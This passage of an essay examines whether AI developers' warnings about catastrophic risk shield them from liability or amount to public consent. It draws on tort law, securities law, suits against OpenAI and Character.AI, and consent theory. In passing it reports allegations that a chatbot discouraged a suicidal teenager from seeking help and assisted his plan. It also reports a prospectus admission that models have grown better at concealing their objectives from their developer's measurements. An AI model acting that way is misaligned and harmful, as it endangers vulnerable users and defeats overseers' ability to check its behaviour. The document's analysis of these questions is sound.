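The American Law Institute abandoned that position in 1998, in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under comment l to section 2, a manufacturer that can reasonably adopt a safer design must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. The comment's reasons are that a warning may not reach the product's users, and that those it does reach may be inattentive or lack a strong enough motive to follow it.

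The Texas Supreme Court followed this reasoning in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air by an explosion. A jury found the tyre defective because the manufacturer could have used a stronger bead, the reinforced edge that grips the rim, and the court upheld that finding. The manufacturer was liable for the design even though the mechanic had ignored a clear and specific warning that he could easily have obeyed.

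A warning helps a manufacturer against a claim that it failed to warn, but lawyers plead that claim separately from a claim that the design is defective. The parents' complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's death, makes both claims, each in negligence and in strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. A defendant with excellent warnings could defeat the failure-to-warn counts and still lose on the design-defect counts.

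Comment l also helps developers, because it says that adequate warnings will normally be enough if no safer design is reasonably available. A developer could argue that nobody yet knows how to build a powerful model that people can't misuse, so a candid warning is all that the law can require. But a plaintiff only needs to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the harm. That alternative could be a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens, or tighter limits on what a software agent can do without permission. The rule also makes most sense when the person who reads the warning is the one in danger, because warning a customer does little to protect his neighbours.

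Courts haven't settled whether these rules apply to AI, since product liability covers products and developers say they provide services. The furthest a court had gone by 2025 was in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas expressed in it (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). She also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed, because Garcia had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

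Garcia's claim concerns a warning she could have acted on. A warning that AI might one day escape human control would not have told her that a companion app could harm a lonely teenager. A developer can be well known for its warnings and still have failed to warn a particular person about a particular danger.

The AI LEAD Act, which US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the classification by statute by applying product liability to AI systems. According to Rinkerman's summary, it would make developers liable for careless design and careless warnings separately, so a good warning would not excuse a careless design. It would also cover products that are unreasonably dangerous when people misuse them in foreseeable ways.

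### The cigarette precedent

Cigarette labels are the best precedent for using warnings as a shield against liability. Since 1966, federal law has required cigarette packets in the United States to carry a health warning. A 1969 amendment strengthened the wording and barred the states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labelled cigarettes.

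Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued three tobacco companies, and in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) the Supreme Court held that the 1965 cigarette labelling law removed no claims for damages. The 1969 law did remove claims that the companies should have put more or clearer warnings in their later advertising, and claims that their advertising had played down the warnings on the packet. The labels therefore protected the companies from both kinds of claim as long as they carried the words Congress had chosen.

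After the decision, smokers could still sue over the companies' express promises about their cigarettes, false statements of fact, and a conspiracy to conceal the dangers. The companies conceded that the law did not generally affect a state's power to require safer designs. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle claims for the costs of treating smokers.

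Congress gave the cigarette companies their legal shield by writing the warning and making it exclusive. The companies did not earn it by being candid, and for decades they had publicly denied what their own research showed. AI developers have no such shield, because no federal law prescribes a warning about AI catastrophe or stops a state court from requiring more. A developer could lobby for such a law, and the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have had a similar effect, but the protection would then come from the legislature, not from the developer's own warnings. Legislators would also have to decide that a label was an adequate response to the danger, which is easier to believe about cigarettes because smokers can avoid the danger by not smoking.

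Even cigarette labels did little for people who breathed other people's smoke. Flight attendants who had never smoked brought a class action over smoke in aircraft cabins, and the tobacco companies settled it in 1997 by agreeing to pay $300 million for a research foundation. The attendants kept the right to sue individually. They knew they were breathing smoke, and like Smith, they were exposed to the danger at work.

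Cipollone's case also shows how a warning can influence jurors. The jury found that Liggett had failed to warn her adequately before 1966, but also that she had voluntarily and unreasonably faced a known danger. It assigned her 80% of the responsibility, so under New Jersey law her estate recovered nothing for the failure to warn. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for broken promises about the cigarettes, but that award was overturned on appeal.

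Experiments suggest that other people would reason like those jurors. In the 1990s the psychologists Kenneth Laughery, Michael Wogalter and various colleagues gave participants descriptions of accidents with consumer products and asked them to divide responsibility among the manufacturer, the user and sometimes others. The researchers varied, for example, how obvious the hazard was and how explicit the warning was. Participants tended to hold the manufacturer more responsible when the warning was missing or vague, and the user more responsible when the warning was clear and the user could have avoided the hazard.

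This is evidence about what people think, and a candid developer might well benefit from it in front of a jury, but it is weaker evidence that responsibility really moves. If participants have to divide a fixed total, any points they add to the user's share must come off someone else's, so a study of that design would record a transfer even if the participants believed responsibility was shared. The accidents also involved users who could have followed an instruction, such as wearing gloves or keeping a container away from heat, whereas an essay about the possible end of civilisation gives its readers no such instruction.

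### Anthropic's prospectus and its shareholders

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic followed its confidential draft with a public preliminary prospectus that shareholders, paying users and bystanders could all read. As quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company reported that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

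The sentence is more guarded than the headlines about it. It describes people's concerns about what advanced AI in general could do if safeguards are poor. In other passages, Anthropic wrote that its own most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It described its safeguards as incomplete and said people had already got around them.

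Of the three readers, an investor who buys the shares has the weakest complaint, though only about financial losses. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a prospectus makes a material false statement or misleads by omission. If Anthropic's models caused a disaster and the share price collapsed, a shareholder could hardly claim that the company had hidden the possibility.

Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts read an optimistic forecast together with the warnings around it. If the warnings are specific enough, the forecast could not have misled a reasonable investor. The leading example concerns the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City, which Donald Trump financed by selling $675 million of bonds. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but the casino did not. In 1993 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the bondholders'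 suit because the prospectus had also warned in detail that the casino had no operating history and might not cover its interest payments. The court added that warnings had to address the particular forecast, so boilerplate would not have been enough.

Congress wrote a version of the doctrine into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The Act's "safe harbour" protects a company's forecasts if they are accompanied by meaningful cautionary language, but it expressly excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic would therefore have to rely on the older judge-made doctrine, which remains available.

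That doctrine covers statements about the future but does not excuse a company for misdescribing the present. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Facebook's investors could sue because the company had described the misuse of its users' data as something that might happen, when it had allegedly already happened. This may explain why Anthropic wrote that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports another frank admission, that the company's models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline as a result".

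An investor who accepts all this has accepted the risk of losing her investment, but not the risk of dying in an epidemic that someone engineered with Anthropic's help. Buying the shares didn't put her in any more danger of that, and her family would have the same claim for her death as any other family. Helping to pay for the models may be a reason to hold her partly responsible for the danger, but that reason would apply even if she had never opened the prospectus.

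### The paying user and *Raine v. OpenAI*

Suppose a Claude subscriber has read the same sentence and keeps paying. A more specific passage in the prospectus would be stronger evidence that she knew of a risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned that models could take actions contrary to a user's intentions, such as gaining access to other people's systems. If she read this, gave an agent full access to her company's computers and lost her files, Anthropic could fairly argue that she had known the danger and chosen to face it. The argument would be weaker if her employer had required her to use the agent.

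A Claude subscriber would face AI's catastrophic risks even if she didn't subscribe, so paying for Claude does not show that she is willing to accept them.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best guide to how a developer uses warnings against a user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking help and gave him practical assistance with his suicide.

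OpenAI answered in November 2025, arguing that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It cited terms of use that forbid people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or bypass its safety measures. It also cited a clause in which users acknowledge that they use the service "at your sole risk". It blamed his death partly on his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care", and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Separately, it argued that the claims were barred by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that has largely protected websites from suits over content that other people post.

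The "sole risk" clause, OpenAI's attempt at an express agreement, has several weaknesses. California law lets minors cancel most contracts. If Adam needed a parent's consent to use ChatGPT and didn't have it, as OpenAI argues, it is awkward for the company to argue also that he was bound by the terms he accepted. And under the 1998 Restatement, disclaimers do not defeat product liability claims for injuries to people from new products, though this helps the Raines only if the court treats ChatGPT as a product.

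The 100 messages are a better argument, but they don't establish that Adam accepted the risk the suit is about. A message with a suicide hotline number is about the danger of suicide, while the Raines' complaint is about the danger that ChatGPT would keep a suicidal boy talking and help him plan. To have assumed that risk, Adam would have had to know about it and understand it, and few people would say that a 16-year-old in that condition was making a free choice. OpenAI's phrase about reasonable care comes from the doctrine of contributory negligence, which in California reduces damages without ending the claim. The company also says that he had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years before he used ChatGPT. If so, that is a serious argument about what caused his death, but not about whether he consented to the risk.

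The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the company had given the court the fuller record under seal.

In late January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raines' suit with similar ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12. All were on hold until the court assigned a trial judge. The proceeding is now called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December, still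 treated whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

### The bystander

Anthropic's sentence about humanity mostly concerns bystanders, who have neither bought nor used its products. Almost every element of assumption of risk fails for them.

Most bystanders will never read a prospectus. Press coverage of the filing would not settle the matter, because a court would ask what the injured person knew. A reader who did see the warning would learn that something terrible might happen, but not what, when or through which model. It is doubtful that this counts as understanding a particular risk. The voluntary element fails too, because a person can't leave the area that a global catastrophe would reach. The bystander has also done nothing to show that she accepts the risk, unlike Murphy, who stepped on to the belt, or the spectator, who walked towards the fireworks.

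Bystanders can assume a risk by agreeing to it. *Section 16.33 Assumption of Risk* (2016) quotes the Restatement on a landowner who expressly lets someone carry out blasting near his land, knowing how dangerous it is. If the blasting goes wrong, he can't recover damages. A neighbour who had only received a leaflet about the blasting would keep his claim. An AI developer would need consent like the landowner's from each person it endangered.

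Bystanders have already begun to sue. On 10 February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed the killer's first account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. The victims' relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 suits. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them.

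In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the suits. It argues that the American constitution protects conversations with chatbots as speech, that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and that the company had no duty to protect third parties. Psychotherapists in California have a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI says that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Infobae does not report OpenAI arguing that the victims had accepted a risk.

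A bystander who has accepted no risk may still lose her case. She has to show that the developer owed her a duty, broke it and caused her injury, and the developer can contest each of these without mentioning its warnings. The family of Tiru Chabba, who died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, allege that OpenAI failed to warn the public of dangers it had foreseen, and evidence of frequent public warnings would help OpenAI against that claim. But according to Rinkerman, the family's other claims include defective design, negligence and letting a dangerous person use the system, and warnings would not answer those. It is also unclear what Chabba could have done with a warning. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Florida suits too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

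A bystander who kept her claim after a catastrophe might find that the developer couldn't pay. Anthropic told investors that such an event might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams argued from this kind of disclosure that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that only regulation beforehand will work for a catastrophe. The article complained that nobody had asked the public whether it was willing to run the risk. The law would still hold the developer liable for the whole loss, but the victims would bear whatever part exceeded the company's assets.

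## Has the public consented by being told and not stopping it?

In court, a developer has to show that the particular person who got hurt had accepted the risk. A looser argument holds that the public as a whole has accepted it. Since at least 2023, AI companies have warned publicly that their technology might end in catastrophe, but hundreds of millions of people use the products. Citizens of democracies could have elected politicians who would stop the work, and they haven't. On this argument, a public that knows about a danger, enjoys the benefits and lets the work go on can't complain if things go badly.

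Such consent would be *tacit consent*, which people give by silence or conduct instead of words. Philosophers have argued about it for more than three centuries because hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to obey a government either.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that only consent can put a person under a government's authority. Since few people had sworn allegiance, he added that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly agrees to obey its laws while there. Owning land, lodging somewhere for a week or travelling on the highway was enough. By this reasoning, using a chatbot might count as consent to the risks of AI.

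David Hume answered in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on his daily wages can't freely choose to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep, and who doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

Suppose the passenger wakes up and the captain tells him the hull may give way. He now knows about the danger but still has nowhere to go. People who hear the developers' most serious warnings are in much the same position.

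But Hume's reply only shows that staying on the ship isn't consent. The passenger could still protest to the captain, and the argument about AI relies partly on the public's failure to protest. Whether that failure matters depends on when silence counts as agreement.

### Simmons's five conditions

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons defines consent as knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you may act. His account there revises his 1976 article "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation".

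Silence can count as consent. Simmons imagines a company chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and that attendance is mandatory, then asks if there are any objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed and has to attend. Simmons thinks their silence counts as consent because the situation meets five conditions, all of which are necessary.

*People must know that someone is asking for their consent.* The board members know they are being asked, but the public doesn't, because no developer has asked. Someone who had read every warning and every call for regulation would know what the developers feared and what they wanted from government, but would have no reason to think that they would take her silence as a yes.

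*There must be a definite period for objections, and people must know how to object.* When an American agency proposes a regulation, it usually publishes the text and takes comments until a fixed date. OpenAI has collected public opinions on how its models should behave, but developers don't hold a comment period on whether to build their next model. Elections have fixed dates, but voters choose candidates, not whether a company should build its next model.

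*It must be clear when the time for objecting is over.* In the boardroom, that time ends when the chairman moves on to the next item. AI companies release one model after another, and no one declares the question closed, so a person who has said nothing so far may still be making up her mind.

*Objecting must be reasonably easy.* Simmons's example of a failure is a board whose members can dissent only by turning a perfect back handspring. Signing a petition is much easier than that, so AI comes closer to meeting this condition than it does to meeting the first three. But silence is poor evidence of agreement when people expect an objection to have no effect. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who was thinking of *The Terminator* when he said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control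 it". If he never signs a petition, the most likely explanation is that he has given up.

*The consequences of objecting must not be too severe.* If a chairman required anyone who objected to cut off an arm, he could not treat silence as consent. In a democracy most people can criticise AI companies without penalty, though an employee who refuses to use AI may lose her job. In an authoritarian state, organising a protest against the national AI programme could lead to prison.

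### Users who never meant to agree

A defender of the argument could instead point to what people do. Locke's examples were all of people enjoying something, and people who use AI every day enjoy it too.

Simmons thinks Locke confused acts that express consent with acts that only "imply" it, meaning that they may bind a person as if she had consented. Someone who joins a baseball game may be bound to obey the umpire even though he never agreed to, because he is taking advantage of an arrangement that works only if all the players obey. Perhaps heavy users of AI have obligations of this sort. A firm that has cut its costs by using Claude would look hypocritical if it complained that Anthropic should never have built it. But a fair obligation for the firm would more naturally be to bear a share of the burdens, such as the cost of safety rules, than to give up its claims after a disaster. People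 who don't use AI would have no such obligation.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, defined consent more broadly. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes his example of a notice telling visitors that anyone who enters a park must follow certain rules. A visitor who goes in usually wants to enjoy the park and doesn't intend to take on an obligation. For Raz, she consents if she believes that her behaviour will change what someone else is entitled or obliged to do, that it will do so because she acts with this belief, and that others will understand it that way. A published warning is more like the park notice than like a question at a board meeting. But a man who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe doesn't believe he is giving OpenAI permission to expose him to an epidemic.

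Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a lawyer might, as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that people have actually consented. On this view, if the public stays silent, anyone who denies that it consented has to prove it. Whether anyone can do that for AI depends on what people have said when asked.

### What people say when asked

Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about AI since Amodei's September essay. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. In an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, two-thirds said the federal government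 was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

Answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but in the October poll only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The two results are compatible because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. Even the lower figure suggests that one American in three thinks this technology could well kill everyone.

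Simmons would not accept any of this as proof that the public hasn't consented. He separates consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval, so a board member who hates early meetings but didn't object to Tuesday's still has to attend. Polls measure attitudes, but they do matter against Davis's version, because it is hard to presume that people have agreed when most of them say that the work is going too fast and that the government should do more about it.

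The polls don't show that people want the work to end, though. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the October poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad for them. A developer could fairly conclude that many people accept some risk in return for what AI gives them. But they seem to want more regulation and slower development, and if so, they haven't consented to AI being developed without those conditions.

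Some people have refused consent outright. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute complained that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

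A reader's comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) also quotes poll results from the institute. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, and 64% wanted no superhuman AI at least until it was proved safe. The institute campaigns for a ban, so those figures deserve more caution than the newspapers' polls. Fifty thousand signatures are also few compared with the number of chatbot users. But even if everyone else's silence counts as consent, the people who signed were not silent, so no theory of tacit consent covers them.

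Some public votes have also come close to meeting Simmons's conditions, with a clear proposal, a deadline and an easy way to say no. Roughly 45 measures on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, were on local ballots in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of their views on catastrophic risk. They do show that a public can decide clearly when asked a specific question.

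### Emergency research without consent

When doctors test treatments for cardiac arrest or severe injuries, the patients are unconscious and can't consent, and often nobody can reach the family in time. Since 1996, American regulations have allowed some of these trials to go ahead without consent, under conditions set out in the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*.

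An independent ethics committee must first find that the patients' lives are in danger, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, that taking part could directly benefit them, and that researchers could not feasibly run the trial without the exception. While there is still time to treat the patient, researchers must look for a relative who can consent or object. They must tell patients who recover what happened and let them withdraw without penalty.

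Before the trial starts, researchers also have to tell the communities where it will take place about the plans, risks and expected benefits, and consult the communities' representatives. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), describes public disclosure as a one-way transfer of information and consultation as a discussion that the committee must consider before it decides. The agency treats neither as consent. A community can't consent on behalf of its members, and informing elected officials is not enough even to count as consultation.

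People who work with these rules still confuse consultation and disclosure with consent. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* describes them as meaning that "in essence the community 'consents'", which contradicts the FDA.

The developers' essays and interviews are disclosure in the FDA's sense, though rather incomplete, since a trial's organisers have to describe a particular study and its risks. Developers also have no equivalent of the ethics committee, which can refuse permission. In a trial of a blood substitute called PolyHeme, which ran in American trauma centres from 2003 to 2006, people who didn't want to take part could ask for a bracelet that said so, but people have no way to opt out of an AI catastrophe.

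The requirement of direct benefit also rules out most of the people AI puts at risk. The researchers' patients are already dying, and the treatment might save them. Someone with an incurable cancer might say the same about AI if she believed it would find a cure in time, but a healthy child couldn't.

Medical research is a strict standard for judging AI development, partly because its rules were shaped by doctors' abuse of patients who never agreed to take part. In the Tuskegee study, for example, US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Outside medicine, governments build motorways, which kill people, without asking every resident for consent. So AI development isn't necessarily wrong just because it would break the rules for emergency research. But those rules do show that disclosure has little weight in a field where people have thought hard about how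 to treat those who can't be asked.

### Can a government consent for its citizens?

The motorway example suggests a better argument for the developers. Governments routinely accept risks on their citizens' behalf, and nobody expects them to get each citizen's consent. If elected officials have heard the warnings and allowed the work to continue, perhaps they have consented for everyone they represent.

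Officials can accept a risk on the public's behalf only by making a decision. Common Dreams points out that when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it allowed them to operate only under a federal licence. Americans could therefore say which officials had accepted the risk, and on what terms. A legislature that hasn't voted on AI hasn't accepted its risks in this way. Its members can't claim, as ordinary citizens can, that nobody asked them anything, since Amodei and others have sent them proposals. But Amodei asked them to restrain developers, and ignoring a request to stop a danger isn't the same as approving it.

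The nearest thing to a decision in the United States is President Trump's opposition to slowing AI development, which he justifies by citing competition with China. He won an election and has the authority to set policy, even though two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how he is handling AI. If his policy counts as permission, developers can say that they aren't defying the government, and Trump shares responsibility for the result. But that wouldn't mean the public had given up its right to complain, just as a town council's decision to license a quarry doesn't mean residents have agreed to be hit by flying rocks.

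Voting also doesn't turn the president's permission into each citizen's consent. The political theorist John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replies that the average voter doesn't intend to consent to anything. Even if Plamenatz is right, voters have accepted only that the winner may hold office, not the winner's position on each of hundreds of issues. Someone who cares most about AI may also find nobody to vote for. In Labow's figures, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well.

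A government's power to consent may also have limits. Locke thought that people could not give a government absolute, arbitrary power over their lives, because nobody has such power over his own life. He did accept that governments could risk lives for the common good, as when an officer orders a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon. It is hard to say whether he would have accepted a gamble with the entire population, but the purpose would have to be their protection, and profit or prestige would not be enough.

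Even a perfect decision by American voters would bind only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. People elsewhere have opinions too. In a November 2026 survey of 1,800 Russian adults, 18% said fears that AI could escape human control were definitely justified and 41% said probably justified, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*. A treaty of the kind Andy Burnham has proposed could cover many more people, though some signatory governments would not have been freely elected.

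Nobody can get consent from people who haven't been born. Governments act for them more as trustees than as representatives, since future people can't vote a bad trustee out. A trustee may take risks with a child's inheritance if the child is likely to gain, but she may not stake all of it on a venture that mostly benefits her friends. This standard doesn't always count against AI, because a trustee who refused every risk might deny future people cures and wealth that they would have wanted. After extinction, no future person would exist to complain. Many philosophers think the loss would be terrible anyway, but the reason can't be that future people refused their consent.

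### When is it fair to impose a risk without consent?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has complained that the heads of AI companies are playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth without permission. He has also blamed governments for allowing it.

But lack of permission can't be the whole objection, because people constantly impose risks on one another without asking. A driver might kill a pedestrian, and a plane might crash into a house under its flight path. If everyone had a right not to be exposed to any risk without consent, hardly anyone could do anything. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in a 2012 survey of the philosophical literature on risk. The alternative, allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total costs, could leave a few people bearing the danger so that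 others can profit. Hayenhjelm and Wolff find no fully satisfactory theory between the two, and they think new risks that affect huge numbers of people, such as climate change, are especially hard.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly fits, since each driver endangers the others but most people, including many who don't drive, gain from living in a society with cars. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that risks need justifying even when nothing goes wrong, because imposing a risk takes away safe options, much as setting a trap on a path makes the path unsafe even if nobody steps in it. He too thinks that risks can be permissible without consent, provided that the people who impose them can justify them to those exposed.

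These views let developers defend themselves without pretending that the public has consented. If AI cures diseases and makes the world richer, it may benefit nearly everyone. It is harder to show that the system is fair, because a farmer in Malawi exposes OpenAI's shareholders to no comparable risk and can expect a much smaller share of the profits. Developers could make the exchange fairer by sharing the gains more widely and spending more on safety, and governments could require both, so the defence might work for a better-run industry even if it fails for this one.

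The size of the risk also matters. In December 2025 testimony for Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Russell said humanity would accept a risk of extinction from AI closer to one in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. This was his own judgement of what people would find reasonable, using the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards as a benchmark.

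Amodei's 25% is a chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Still, at one in 100 million a year, the total risk would take about 29 million years to reach 25%. Amodei's figure also exceeds the roughly 17% chance of being shot in one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Even a standard thousands of times looser than Russell's would be far below Amodei's estimate.

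## Does asking for regulation pass the duty to prevent harm to governments?

A developer could drop the claim that the public has consented and argue only that preventing the harm is now the government's job. Its reasons would be that it warned governments of the danger and asked them for rules, and that only a government can bind every company. American tort law has a rule for when the duty to prevent harm passes from the person who created a danger to someone else.

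### When the law lets a duty pass

Under § 452 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a third person's failure to prevent a harm doesn't normally excuse the person whose negligence created the risk. If a contractor leaves a hole in the road and a police officer walks past without reporting it, the contractor is still liable to the cyclist who falls in. The exception is when the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to the third person "because of lapse of time or otherwise". The third person's failure is then a *superseding cause*, which ends the negligent person's liability.

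*Pittsburg Reduction Co. v. Horton* (1908) is an example of responsibility shifting. A mining company left blasting caps lying near a school in Arkansas. A boy took some home and played with them in front of his parents. He later traded them to a schoolmate, and one exploded in the schoolmate's hand. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the parents had known about the caps and had not taken them away.

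The Restatement's commentary says no comprehensive rule is possible. The factors it lists are the degree of danger, the character and position of the third person, what that person knows and how likely he is to take proper care, his relation to the victim or the defendant, and the lapse of time. The California Court of Appeal used these factors in *Balido v. Improved Machinery, Inc.* (1972), where a manufacturer had warned someone else about its dangerous product.

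Juana Balido ran a plastic-moulding press at Olympic Plastics. In January 1965 she opened its safety gate and reached in to adjust an insert. The press closed with 175 tons of pressure, and she lost three fingers and part of a fourth. Improved Machinery had designed the press some 14 years earlier with a gate switch that, if badly adjusted, let the press close while the gate was still partly open. The company had since learned that similar presses were injuring people and that California required better protection. It told Olympic several times that the press didn't meet the state's standards and offered a package of safety devices for $500 with free installation, but Olympic never bought it.

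The trial judge dismissed the case against Improved without sending it to the jury, because he thought Olympic's disregard of the warnings was a superseding cause. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the intentional misconduct claim, since Improved had not tried to hide anything, but by two votes to one it revived the claims for negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability. Without finding Improved liable, it held that a jury should decide whether Improved ought to have foreseen that the owner of a second-hand press would ignore the warnings and refuse to spend the money. California's courts have kept to this approach, and in *Paverud v. Niagara Machine & Tool Works* (1987) the Court of Appeal cited *Balido* when it again treated superseding cause as a question of fact.

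The Court of Appeal contrasted Improved with Ford, which had discovered a faulty bonnet catch and offered owners a free replacement. One owner refused, and when a later owner of the car had an accident, a Tennessee court excused Ford. The judges also distinguished two cases in which DuPont had warned a soybean processor that DuPont's chemical made cattle feed poisonous. The warning ended DuPont's liability, but the feed endangered only cattle.

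Justice Compton dissented. He thought Improved had done the one significant thing it could do, because the press was in Olympic's factory and Improved could neither seize it nor force its way in to change it. He also worried that manufacturers would stop giving warnings if they got no legal benefit from them. This is the judicial argument most sympathetic to a developer that is candid about AI risk, but it depends mainly on the manufacturer no longer controlling the product. A company that runs its models on its own computers still has that control, and can restrict a model or switch it off without anyone's permission. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download and later finds it dangerous does not. It can't get the copies back, so warning people may be the most it can do, although it chose to put itself in that position.

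### What governments did with the request

When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, the United States already had a procedure for checking powerful models. A June executive order let the government, with developers' agreement, examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). The administration had not published the framework behind the order, and a coalition of advocacy groups asked it to do so on 9 September in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

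President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Associated Press, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). He and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

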